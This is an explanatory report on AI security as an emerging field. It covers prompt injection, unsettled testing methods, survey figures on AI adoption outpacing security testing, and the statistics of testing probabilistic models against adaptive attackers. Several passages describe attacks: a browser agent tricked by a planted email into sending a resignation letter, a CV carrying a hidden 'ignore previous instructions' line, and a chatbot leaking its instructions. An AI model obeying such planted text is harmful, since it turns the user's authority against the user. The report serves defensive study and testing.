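# AI security as a new frontier in cybersecurity: fast adoption and unsettled testing methods

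## What AI security is and why practitioners call it a frontier

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems from attackers who try to manipulate them, steal from them or disable them. These systems include chatbots that answer customers, assistants that summarise documents, and programs that read a person's email and act on it. Much of the work is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Other branches of cybersecurity have had decades to work out how to do this kind of testing and whom to trust with it, while AI security in its current form is only a few years old. Practitioners often call it a frontier, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

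### The basic terms

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined system, and it ends in a report of flaws to fix. According to PCI SSC's *Information Supplement* (2008), guidance from the council that runs the payment card industry's security rules, a vulnerability assessment only identifies and lists weaknesses, while a penetration tester tries to exploit them to learn whether an intruder could get in. If the tester succeeds, the owner should fix the weakness and the tester should repeat the test until no attack succeeds. This advice is based on the assumption that a system that resists an attack today will resist the same attack tomorrow.

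A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, files or code, usually with an LLM choosing the actions. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can type it directly into a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the victim is usually the person who asked the model for help and never saw the injected text.

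OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack from the company's own testing of the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while going through the inbox, treats the text as an order, and sends the resignation instead of writing the reply. The attacker needed only an email address and some well-chosen sentences, without stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the browser. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist this class of attack and released it to all Atlas users.

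### AI security and AI-enabled security work

AI security differs from AI-enabled security work, which uses AI tools to attack, test or defend any computer system. A tester who asks a chatbot to look for bugs in a bank's website is doing AI-enabled security work, but trying to make the bank's own chatbot reveal another customer's balance is AI security, because the target is an AI system.

Surveys and credentials often mix AI security with AI-enabled security work. The page headed SANS Institute's *SEC536* (2026) is an example. SANS trains security staff, and SEC536 is a course in penetration testing AI systems, which is AI security. But the text under that heading reports a survey of 536 security and IT practitioners, which found that 61% now use AI in red team work (simulated attacks on an organisation that has agreed to them), up from 33% in 2025. That is AI-enabled security work, so the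 figure is not evidence that three in five security teams test AI systems. Likewise, the "AI-enabled attacks" that 78% of organisations reported as confirmed or suspected in the past year are attacks made with AI, whatever their target.

The two activities sometimes overlap, with AI as both the tool and the target. OpenAI found the resignation-letter attack by training a second LLM to act as the attacker. This model proposed a malicious text, and a simulator ran the browser agent against it. The attacking model then received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions and used it to revise the text, repeating the process several times. OpenAI reported that the attacks found this way could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies its human testers had not come up with.

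### Where the word "frontier" comes from

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote a long post on X about the risks of letting an agent use a browser. He listed what OpenAI had done to reduce them: extensive red-teaming, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, overlapping guardrails, and new systems to detect attacks. He then conceded that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that adversaries would spend significant time and resources on it. Later writers have quoted this remark. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reproduced much of the post on 22 October with a running commentary, and Fortune (2025) quoted the same sentence.

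Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed prompt injection since people began discussing it in 2022, welcomed the candour, but the list did not reassure him much. He wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

The subtitle of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published on 7 November, is "a frontier security challenge". OpenAI uses "frontier" here to mean a hard research problem that will keep changing as models gain abilities and access to more data. It compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, and added that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in significant numbers. By December OpenAI had become more pessimistic about eliminating the problem. It said that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", although it expected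 to keep reducing the risk.

Retellings have since merged these statements. In *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, Hussein Bahmad, who manages penetration testers at the security firm NVISO, credits OpenAI's security chief with calling the problem frontier, unsolved and unlikely ever to be fully solved. Stuckey did use the first two words, but the prediction matches OpenAI's December article, published two months later. The difference affects how testers should work. They can reasonably wait for a fix to an unsolved problem and then check that it works, but if nobody expects a fix, they have to find out how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do.

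Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, described a gold rush in innovation and a "Wild, Wild West in cybersecurity". Donavan Cheah sits on a working group at ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. ETSI (2026), one of the three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations, used more sober terms when it announced its own AI security standard. It called AI "a distinct cybersecurity challenge that traditional software has not offered". Its examples included data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) and indirect prompt injection.

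Most of these speakers stand to gain from calling AI security a frontier. OpenAI sells the agent, and calling a problem "unsolved" lowers what customers can reasonably expect of the agent. NVISO sells security tests, and ETSI was launching a standard. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to examine what the term means.

### Three things "frontier" can mean

People who call AI security a frontier may mean that its flaws are new in kind, that testers have no agreed method, or that the field has no recognised profession.

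The claim about new flaws has the strongest technical basis. Cheah contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's text separately so that the text can never run as a command. Nobody has an equivalent defence against prompt injection. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, whom Willison quotes, think the problem may be unsolvable in today's LLMs because nothing inside the model marks which text has authority. Cheah concludes that a tester can offer only statistical assurance about an AI system, with wide uncertainty.

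Goh (2026), in *Why “AI Pentesting” is the Wrong Term*, raises a good objection to making too much of this. Goh argues that a serious attacker who targets a company's AI system does mostly ordinary things: gets past the outer defences, moves through the internal network, takes over the AI service, and then steals training data or tampers with the documents the AI uses. In this view, an AI model is "just another highly privileged node on the network", and an experienced tester already has most of the skills. Goh works for OffSec, a training company that sells a course built on this idea, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the point about networks seems right. It fits the resignation letter less well, since that attack involved no intrusion. Both kinds of attack exist, and the dispute is about how common each is.

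Goh and Bahmad agree that methods for testing AI security are unsettled. Goh complains that clients who ask for this testing don't always know what they are asking for, and that vendors often just run a checklist of prompt injections against an isolated model. NVISO describes a team that did roughly this. Its chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions, and the team tested it against known tricks and was satisfied with the coverage. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a small variation on one of those tricks. Bahmad says that standards and frameworks for AI security are "still evolving".

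Outside checks can be even more limited. Stuckey's post described a "Watch Mode", in which the agent stops work on a sensitive site if the user looks away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and on a banking site, switched to another application, and found that the agent kept working. His observation is useful, but it comes from one person on one afternoon, and without an agreed testing method it's hard to say what more would be needed to establish it as a finding.

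Goh's complaint implies that AI security is a frontier in the sense that it lacks a profession, though none of the people quoted here uses the word specifically that way. A client who doesn't know what to ask for, and whose vendor may be reading from a list, has no independent way to tell whether a tester is competent. In older fields, the client would look for a qualification or an accredited firm.

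Recognised professionals can routinely test for a flaw that nobody has solved. Social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access, is an example. People can still be deceived, yet PCI SSC was already telling companies in 2008 to consider including social engineering in penetration tests. OpenAI likens prompt injection to scams. If the comparison holds, prompt injection could remain a permanent flaw even as AI security becomes an ordinary profession.

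### How web application security became structured

Web application security is a precedent for a field going from improvisation to routine. A web application is a program that people use through a browser, such as an online bank or a shop. In the early 2000s companies guarded their networks with firewalls and paid much less attention to these programs. Williams (2003), in *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, complained that attacks "sail past firewalls" because they travel inside legal web requests. Prompt injection poses a similar problem, because the attack can arrive inside text that the AI system is meant to accept.

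The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community, published its first Top Ten list of common flaws on 13 January 2003, and Jeff Williams announced it. The list gave buyers and sellers a shared vocabulary, though it was not a test or a standard. Stephen Christey of the research organisation MITRE, an early supporter, pointed out that customers could now ask vendors to meet a minimum set of expectations.

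Christey also edited the CVE List, an older and more general resource that gives each publicly known software flaw its own entry so that everyone can refer to it by the same label. CVE's *History* dates the public launch to September 1999, with 321 entries. In July 2003 NIAC, a council that advised the US government on infrastructure, began work on a common severity score. Its *Summary of Report Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) dates the final report to 12 October 2004. The score combined seven basic measurements of a flaw with others that depend on time and on the setting. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, then took over as the score's custodian, as Cisco announced.

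A tester also needs to know what to try. OWASP's *Testing Guide Frontispiece* (2014) dates version 1.0 of the OWASP Testing Guide to December 2004. The guide grew from 64 test cases in version 3 (September 2008) to 87 in version 4 (2014), but the editors still urged testers to devise their own cases for each application rather than simply accept the listed ones.

The obligation to test came early. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) is dated 15 December 2004, the same month as the first Testing Guide. It applied to every merchant and service provider that stored, processed or transmitted card data. Requirement 6.5 referred developers to the OWASP Top Ten. Under requirement 11.3, companies had to penetration-test their networks and applications at least once a year and after any significant change. They also had to include the card industry's security rules in their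 contracts with any third party that had access to card data.

Much of what would make such a test trustworthy came later. CREST, a membership body that accredits security firms and examines individual testers, dates its work from 2006 in *Our Vision* and now counts over 500 accredited companies. The OSCP, a hands-on exam, first ran in 2007, according to the company timeline in OffSec's *Build cyber workforce resilience with continuous learning & skill development*. So for some time, thousands of companies had to buy or perform a service that had few outside marks of quality. As late as 2008, the card industry's guidance allowed any qualified outsider or experienced employee to do the test, noted that several methodologies existed, and set no requirements for the report.

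A standard for the applications themselves came last. OWASP's *ASVS 2009 Web Application Standard* (2009) sets out four levels of verification, rising from automated scanning, through manual testing and design review, to a search for malicious code. An application reaches a level only after its owner has dealt with the flaws and someone has verified it again. OWASP wanted to even out the differences in rigour between the verification services on the market, and intended the levels for use in contracts. OWASP's *Getting Started Using ASVS* (2009) promised a common measure with repeatable results, but conceded that the standard was too new for any application to have been tested against it.

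Web application security took a little over six years to get from the first Top Ten to the verification standard. Four years in, it had its list of flaws, a testing guide and a borrowed severity score, but no standard for products. People began discussing prompt injection four years ago, so by this comparison AI security is not obviously late.

### A yardstick of six parts

The web's history suggests six things that a settled testing field has. The yardstick is original here and has no official standing.

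| What a settled field has | What it lets people do | The web's version |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed method | Know what a test should cover | OWASP Testing Guide, 2004 |
| A severity score | Decide what to fix first | Common Vulnerability Scoring System, 2004 |
| A way to report and record flaws | Refer to the same flaw by the same label | CVE List, 1999 |
| A standard for products | State in a contract how secure a product must be | OWASP verification standard, 2009 |
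| Qualifications for people | Recognise a competent tester | OSCP exam, 2007 |
| Accreditation for firms | Recognise a competent supplier | CREST, 2006 |

The table intentionally omits the duty to test. That duty creates demand for tests, and the card industry's experience suggests that demand can arise years before there is any way to tell a good test from a bad one.

Only the method and the product standard were made specifically for web applications. The CVE List and the severity score cover software flaws in general, the OSCP is a general penetration testing exam, and CREST accredits many kinds of security firms. Web security could borrow these because a flaw in a web application, like most software flaws, is either present or absent and stays fixed once a programmer repairs it. If Cheah is right that AI systems allow only statistical assurance, AI security may not be able to borrow them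 as easily.

A date in the right-hand column is also weak evidence of use, as OWASP's remark about its brand-new standard shows. It therefore makes sense to check, for each of the six items, whether AI security has it on paper and then whether anyone relies on it. Having all six does not make a field safe. Attackers still break into web applications, but the owner of one can commission a test, understand the result and compare it with someone else's.

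## How far adoption has outrun security testing

Organisations have adopted AI faster than they have learned to check its security, but survey estimates of the gap vary widely. The most useful comparison comes from the British government, which asked the same businesses about their AI adoption and their security practices. About a fifth had adopted AI tools by late 2025, and at most about a third of those had any security practices for them.

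### How many organisations use AI

The main official figures for the United States come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million to ask whether they used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported on 4 December that 25.0% of establishments use AI, according to the latest result. The article adds that "another 28.2%" expect to use it within six months, but that figure probably includes current users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, treats the equivalent figure that way.

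Businesses are also adopting AI faster than they predicted. Adoption matched their forecasts in the first half of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), but it is now 2.3 percentage points higher than they forecast six months ago.

These figures are hard to compare over time because the Census Bureau has changed its question, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. It then broadened the question, and the share was around 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. Some of the rise from 12% to 30% is therefore due to the new wording. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial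 Intelligence or AI)". The 25.0% figure probably comes from this version.

Between August and December 2025, 21% of UK businesses said they had adopted some AI tools, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Among large businesses, the figure was 45%. Another 10% of all businesses were adopting AI or actively considering it, and almost half said AI was not relevant to them.

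Surveys of different people produce much higher adoption figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compared the Census figures with those from the consultancy McKinsey and Ramp, a company that can see what businesses pay for.

| Survey | Who and when | What counted as adoption | Share |
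|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | US businesses, late 2026 | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses, August to December 2025 | Having adopted some AI tools | 21% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's payment data, September 2026 | Any payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, published February 2026 | Active use by the firm | 69% |
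| McKinsey, in Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Company size explains part of the spread between the surveys' results. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while most businesses in the official surveys are small. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as covering "more than half of all businesses". This is misleading because the figure covers only businesses in Ramp's data.

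Counting people as well as firms is useful for security purposes because a large employer usually has more to lose. The Census working paper put adoption at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reported that about 41% of workers surveyed in November 2025 said they used generative AI for work.

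A good count of deployed agents is harder to find. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has a box on "the widespread adoption of AI agents" that contains no number. The Census question long listed virtual agents as just one example of AI, alongside others such as voice recognition. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations it studied had deployed agents to hunt for threats and respond to them. But that figure covers security work, so it is weak evidence of how many companies use agents for other tasks, such as reading their customers' email.

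### How many organisations check it

The most encouraging figure comes from a survey that the World Economic Forum published with the consultancy Accenture in January 2026. The respondents included chief information security officers and more than 100 chief executives. In the survey, 64% said their organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. The 64% is made up of 40% who said they reviewed their tools periodically and 24% who said they did so once. Another 29% had no process and 7% didn't know, and the Forum combines these two groups when it describes "roughly one-third" as having none.

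An assessment process may not include an adversarial test, in which somebody attacks the system. It might consist only of a supplier questionnaire, a contract review, or a check on where the supplier stores data. A company could do all three for a browser agent and never learn that a stranger's email could make the agent send a resignation letter. The 64% is therefore an upper limit on the share of organisations in the sample whose process includes adversarial testing, and the real share may be far lower.

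DSIT found much less checking. It asked the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The 24% amounts to about 7% of all businesses. Since 21% of all businesses had already adopted AI, at most about 35% of adopters had any such practices, which could be as simple as a rule about what staff may paste into a chatbot.

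*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), published in July, reports on a survey of 536 practitioners, all from organisations that use AI or plan to. It found that 76% of security teams now have a role in governing their organisation's AI, up from 68% in 2025. Yet 54% of practitioners say there are no established frameworks for AI audits, almost the same as the year before (52%). Taken literally, this is debatable, since ETSI, for example, has published an AI security standard. Some respondents may mean that their employer hasn't adopted a framework, or that they haven't heard of one they trust. In any of these cases, a security team would be responsible for AI without an agreed way to judge it.

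SANS also asked practitioners what governance work they do. The most common answer, at 30%, was AI security assessments and penetration testing. The four published answers add up to 91%, which suggests that each person could choose only one. If so, 30% do this as their main governance task, and others may do it occasionally.

Many of the survey's best-known figures concern AI-enabled security work and do not measure this gap. They include the 78% who use AI in their security strategy, the 67% who use it to secure applications, and the figures on red teaming and AI-enabled attacks discussed earlier. The figure 63% appears in two separate findings. The first is about AI as a security tool and gives the share of practitioners who report significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. The second is about AI security and gives the share who cite poor visibility into where their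 organisation uses AI models and what those models expose. A list of "AI-enabled attack techniques" also includes an AI security figure, the 42% who reported adversarial attacks on AI models.

IBM's annual breach study comes closest to measuring adversarial testing. For its 2026 edition, the research firm Ponemon Institute conducted interviews at 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13%. The widely quoted finding that 92% of the organisations with such incidents lacked proper access controls on their AI therefore describes roughly 116 organisations. A more useful figure is that only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data.

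*Policy without control* (2026), an analysis by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, breaks down IBM's findings on AI policy. IBM found that 68% of breached organisations had no AI governance policy in place, up from 63%. Alston & Bird, a law firm, summarised this as 68% lacking policies, though nearly half of that group were writing one. The share with neither a policy nor one in development fell from 41% to 35%, and the share with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%.

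According to ComplexDiscovery, the use of adversarial testing rose from 22% to 25%, while the other five controls that IBM measured in both years declined. Strict approval processes for AI deployments, for instance, fell from 45% to 38%. ComplexDiscovery treats these figures as shares of all breached organisations, which may overstate how common the controls are. When IBM (2025) announced the previous edition, it reported that 34% of organisations that already had a policy did regular audits for unapproved AI, one of the same controls. If the 25% also covers only organisations with a policy, about 8% of the 2026 sample did adversarial testing.

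### Why checking fell behind

Adopting AI takes very little effort. A developer can connect a company's software to a leading model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet) and pay only for usage. The company doesn't have to buy hardware or sign a large contract, so the people who would normally review the purchase may never see it.

Companies often get AI without deciding to buy it, because a supplier adds it to a product they already use. The World Economic Forum says the drive to adopt new AI features "often outpaces security readiness". Customers tend to trust suppliers they know. In the DSIT survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. Large organisations appear more careful, but Bromiley found that among large and smaller organisations together, 69%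 run AI-specific assessments of third parties, yet 47% of the same group trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit. Bromiley concludes, plausibly, that some of these assessments must be form-filling.

Staff also use AI without telling anyone, which security people call shadow AI. In the Census working paper, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Workers sometimes start using AI before their firm formally adopts it, according to the paper. IBM found security incidents involving shadow AI at 43% of breached organisations, compared with 20% the year before. Some of that rise may come from a change in definition, because in its 2025 announcement IBM counted breaches "due to" shadow AI, while the newer figure includes any incident that involved it. Chris Cochran, who works on AI security at SANS, argues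 in the survey report that banning AI makes the problem worse because staff then use it in secret.

Security teams can't test AI systems they don't know about, and they may also struggle to stop known systems. In an ISACA (2026) poll of more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security and related fields, 56% said they did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident.

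Even when a security team objects, managers may want the product anyway. One SANS respondent said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." This happens with ordinary software too. An interviewee at a mid-sized British wholesale or retail firm told DSIT's interviewers that the firm had adopted a customer database without multi-factor authentication, even though the interviewee had pointed out the problem during the rollout.

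Standards can't easily keep up, since they take years to write and AI vendors release new models every few months. Outside requirements like those the card industry imposed on web security also seem to be uncommon. Only 24% of SANS respondents named regulation as the main driver of AI governance in their organisation, while 43% named internal risk management, which is easier to postpone when a launch date approaches.

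### How far to trust the surveys

Most of these surveys come from organisations that benefit if readers worry about AI security. Fourteen companies sponsored the SANS survey, including Microsoft, Google and several security vendors, and SANS Institute sells training, which its report recommends as one of the remedies. IBM sells access controls, and Accenture sells security consulting. But commercial interest can't easily explain the whole gap, because DSIT has no product to sell and found less checking than the World Economic Forum did. The Forum's respondents probably come from larger organisations, which may account for much of the difference.

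Self-reporting is a bigger problem. SANS asked a separate group of 57 senior leaders the same question about AI risk management, and 50% said they had a formal programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. With only 57 leaders, that 14-point difference is barely larger than chance would often produce. But 44% of the leaders also said they were in the early stages of writing AI policy, so some may have claimed both. If senior people generally overestimate how much structure exists, the Forum's 64% is too high, because many of its respondents are senior.

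IBM's sample includes only organisations that suffered a breach, so it may over-represent those with weak controls. However, the researchers thought their selection favoured organisations with more mature security programmes. They did not draw a random sample, and they study different organisations each year, so a rise from 22% to 25% could easily come from the change of sample.

The adoption figures also don't show how much needs security testing. According to the Census working paper, the most common uses of generative AI at work are writing, analysing documents and searching for information. A small shop that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements counts as an adopter, but it has little reason to commission a penetration test of the chatbot and mostly depends on the vendor's testing. A company that connects an agent to its customer records has much more to test, but the headline adoption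 rates count both companies the same way. The surveys therefore can't show how many AI systems with access to sensitive data or powerful tools have gone live without adversarial testing, which is the most important number.

Checking may also be catching up. The Forum's figure rose by 27 points in one year, far more than any of the official adoption rates, and the share of organisations in the SANS survey that assess third-party AI rose from 57% to 69%. More than half of the breached organisations in IBM's survey plan to invest in AI security and governance tools. But most of the growth is in assessments and plans. The share of practitioners in the SANS survey with a formal AI risk programme rose only from 35% to 36%, and fewer organisations in IBM's survey had a finished policy than the year before. The surveys are better evidence that checking lags behind adoption than that the gap is growing.

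Some of the gap between adoption and testing has little to do with AI. Only 13% of British businesses carried out a penetration test of any kind in the 12 months before the DSIT survey, and a business that has never tested its other systems is unlikely to start with AI. But 91% of large businesses had done at least one thing to look for cyber risks, such as a risk assessment or a test, so general neglect of security is a much weaker explanation when they leave AI unchecked.

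## What a standard penetration test misses in an AI system

A company that pays for a penetration test of its chatbot or agent can still get a misleading result, because the usual test depends on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems. Hussein Bahmad of NVISO lists four: the tester can say in advance what the correct output is, the same input always gives the same output, the logic is in the source code, and the security boundaries are explicit. The payment card industry's advice on retesting depends on a fifth assumption, that a repaired flaw stays repaired.

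### Behaviour that changes from run to run

An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two identical requests can therefore get different answers. The same malicious email might fail nine times and work on the tenth, but a tester who saw it fail once would normally rule it out.

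The correct output is also hard to define. Bahmad compares a function that calculates a discount, which should return 10 for an input of 100 every time, with a request to summarise meeting notes, which has many acceptable answers. Testers instead have to set limits on the agent's behaviour, such as never sending the notes outside the company, and check whether it stays within them.

Fixing the random seed and lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the output varies, removes some of the randomness. Bahmad suggests doing this when rerunning old tests after a change. It helps less when searching for new attacks, because the live system may use different settings and an attacker can create a new input by changing one sentence.

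*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), which presents an open-source testing framework from the University of Oulu, argues that testers should combine the results of many runs under the same conditions rather than rely on one. It cites earlier research which found that most testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. Judging whether an attack worked is also difficult. The Oulu framework uses a second language model to decide whether the target gave a forbidden answer, and this judge is right 92% of the time. That may be good enough when half of attacks succeed, but if only 2% succeed, the judge's errors would outnumber the successful attacks. Attacks on agents are often easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent carried out the action, such as sending an email.

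### Hidden logic and unlimited inputs

In ordinary software, a tester with access to the source code can find the line that checks a user's permission and look for ways around it. Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them to learn how the model will respond to a particular email. The response also depends on whatever other text the model is working from. Bahmad warns that tracing a failure to its cause may take specialised tools and people from several teams. A tester may show that an attack works without knowing what the owner should repair.

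Testers have never been able to try every input to a large program, but ordinary code handles many inputs in the same way, so one well-chosen test can stand in for thousands. A test of a language input covers far fewer other inputs. For example, a small variation on a known trick got past NVISO's chatbot. The inputs to an AI system also come from more places. Bahmad's list includes logs, images, audio, sensors, plugins and retrieved documents, and a browser agent may read any page that a stranger has published.

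### Instructions and data

The lack of a boundary between instructions and data is the most serious of these problems. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the argument on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that many experienced web security people assumed prompt injection was a version of SQL injection, and he thinks the comparison is dangerous.

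Parameterised queries stop SQL injection however cleverly the attacker words it, because they let the database treat whatever a visitor types as data, such as a name to look up, rather than as instructions.

David C's example for LLMs is a recruiter's tool that scores whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The tool combines the developer's instruction with the text of each CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developer sees the CV as data, but the model receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts how it continues. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the CV as data, but the label is just more text, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

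David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. The agent that sent the resignation letter fits this description because a stranger got it to use the user's authority to send email. Programmers can mitigate the classic version of this flaw, but David C calls LLMs "inherently" confusable because the confusion comes from the way the model works. Programmers can therefore only make an attack on an LLM less likely or less harmful. He says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

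This argument is about how today's models work, and it doesn't prove that nobody will ever find a remedy. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. A model could also get the distinction right nearly every time without anything enforcing it, but a standard penetration test is a poor way to measure how often it does.

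The history of SQL injection makes his warning more worrying. Attackers knew about it in the 1990s, but by his account the attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few owners had protected them. The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Better practice became normal only after a decade of breaches, even though SQL injection had a dependable fix.

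### How many tries a test needs

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that all n tries fail is (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1-(1-p)^n.

If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it 10 times has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of missing the flaw. An attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester could therefore honestly report finding no flaw in a system that the attacker would probably exploit.

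The same formula gives an upper bound on p when a tester sees no successes in n tries. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bound is the value of p that solves (1-p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success if p = 2% | Upper bound on p after no successes (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 30% |
| 50 | 64% | 6% |
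| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 150 | 95% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The shortcut is rough for small samples, but the exact bound for 10 tries is still 26%, so an attack that fails 10 times in a row could still work about a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than once in a thousand tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries without a success, and that result applies only to one attack on one version of the system.

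An attacker can spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes handled by AI agents. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is 63%.

### Why real attacks depart from the formula

The formula requires every try to have the same chance of success and no try to affect the next. Real tests break both conditions.

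Some targets are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% within ten, which is fairly close to the reported figure, but 99% within a hundred. The rate at a hundred was probably lower because some of the attacks had almost no chance in the situations where Gray Swan tried them.

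Anthropic published similar results for a later model, Claude Opus 5, in July 2026. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. An average success rate can therefore hide a few situations in which an agent is very exposed, and its owner needs to know which ones they are.

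The formula can underestimate the chance of success for an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, because each failure gives the attacker information that may improve the next try. If one malicious text fails a thousand times, the rule of three puts a limit on how often that text works, but not on how often a new text written after studying those failures will work.

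### Fixed and adaptive tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the originally published attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

Newer agents show a similar gap. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The original malicious texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the text and try up to 64 times, the success rates rose to 30.66% to 95.41%.

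The revised attacks also had more tries, so adaptation doesn't account for all of their success. The effect of the extra tries can be roughly estimated by assuming 64 independent tries at the original texts' success rate. Against GPT-5.5, the original texts succeeded on 0.49% of tasks, so 64 tries would succeed about 27% of the time. The adaptive attacker reached 65%. For Kimi K2, the predicted figure is 32% and the actual figure was 95%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the calculation predicts 73%, but the attacker reached only 31%, presumably because many tasks were hard to attack however often it tried. Adaptation clearly matters, but the size of its effect varies a lot between agents.

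Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 give the most striking example of how much depends on the attacker. The attacker in the July test was a tool called Shade, which Gray Swan had trained on the 40 coding scenarios using older Claude models. In September, Anthropic reported results from a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the old attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and the new one in 90.93%. (The old attacker's rate had been 0.56% in July, for reasons that have to do with the test set-up.)

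The weaker test also ranked the models in the wrong order. The old attacker had a 9.26% success rate against Claude Fable 5.1, more than three times its rate against Opus 5. The new attacker had a 56.87% success rate against Fable 5.1 and a higher one against Opus 5. A customer who relied on the first results to choose between them would have picked the model that held up worse against the stronger attacker.

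Anthropic reasonably calls the new test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may expose them. The 90.93% figure is therefore not a forecast of how often attacks on Opus 5 will succeed in practice. The low figures from fixed tests aren't forecasts either, and treating them as forecasts is more dangerous because it makes a system's owner feel safe.

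### What partial defences achieve

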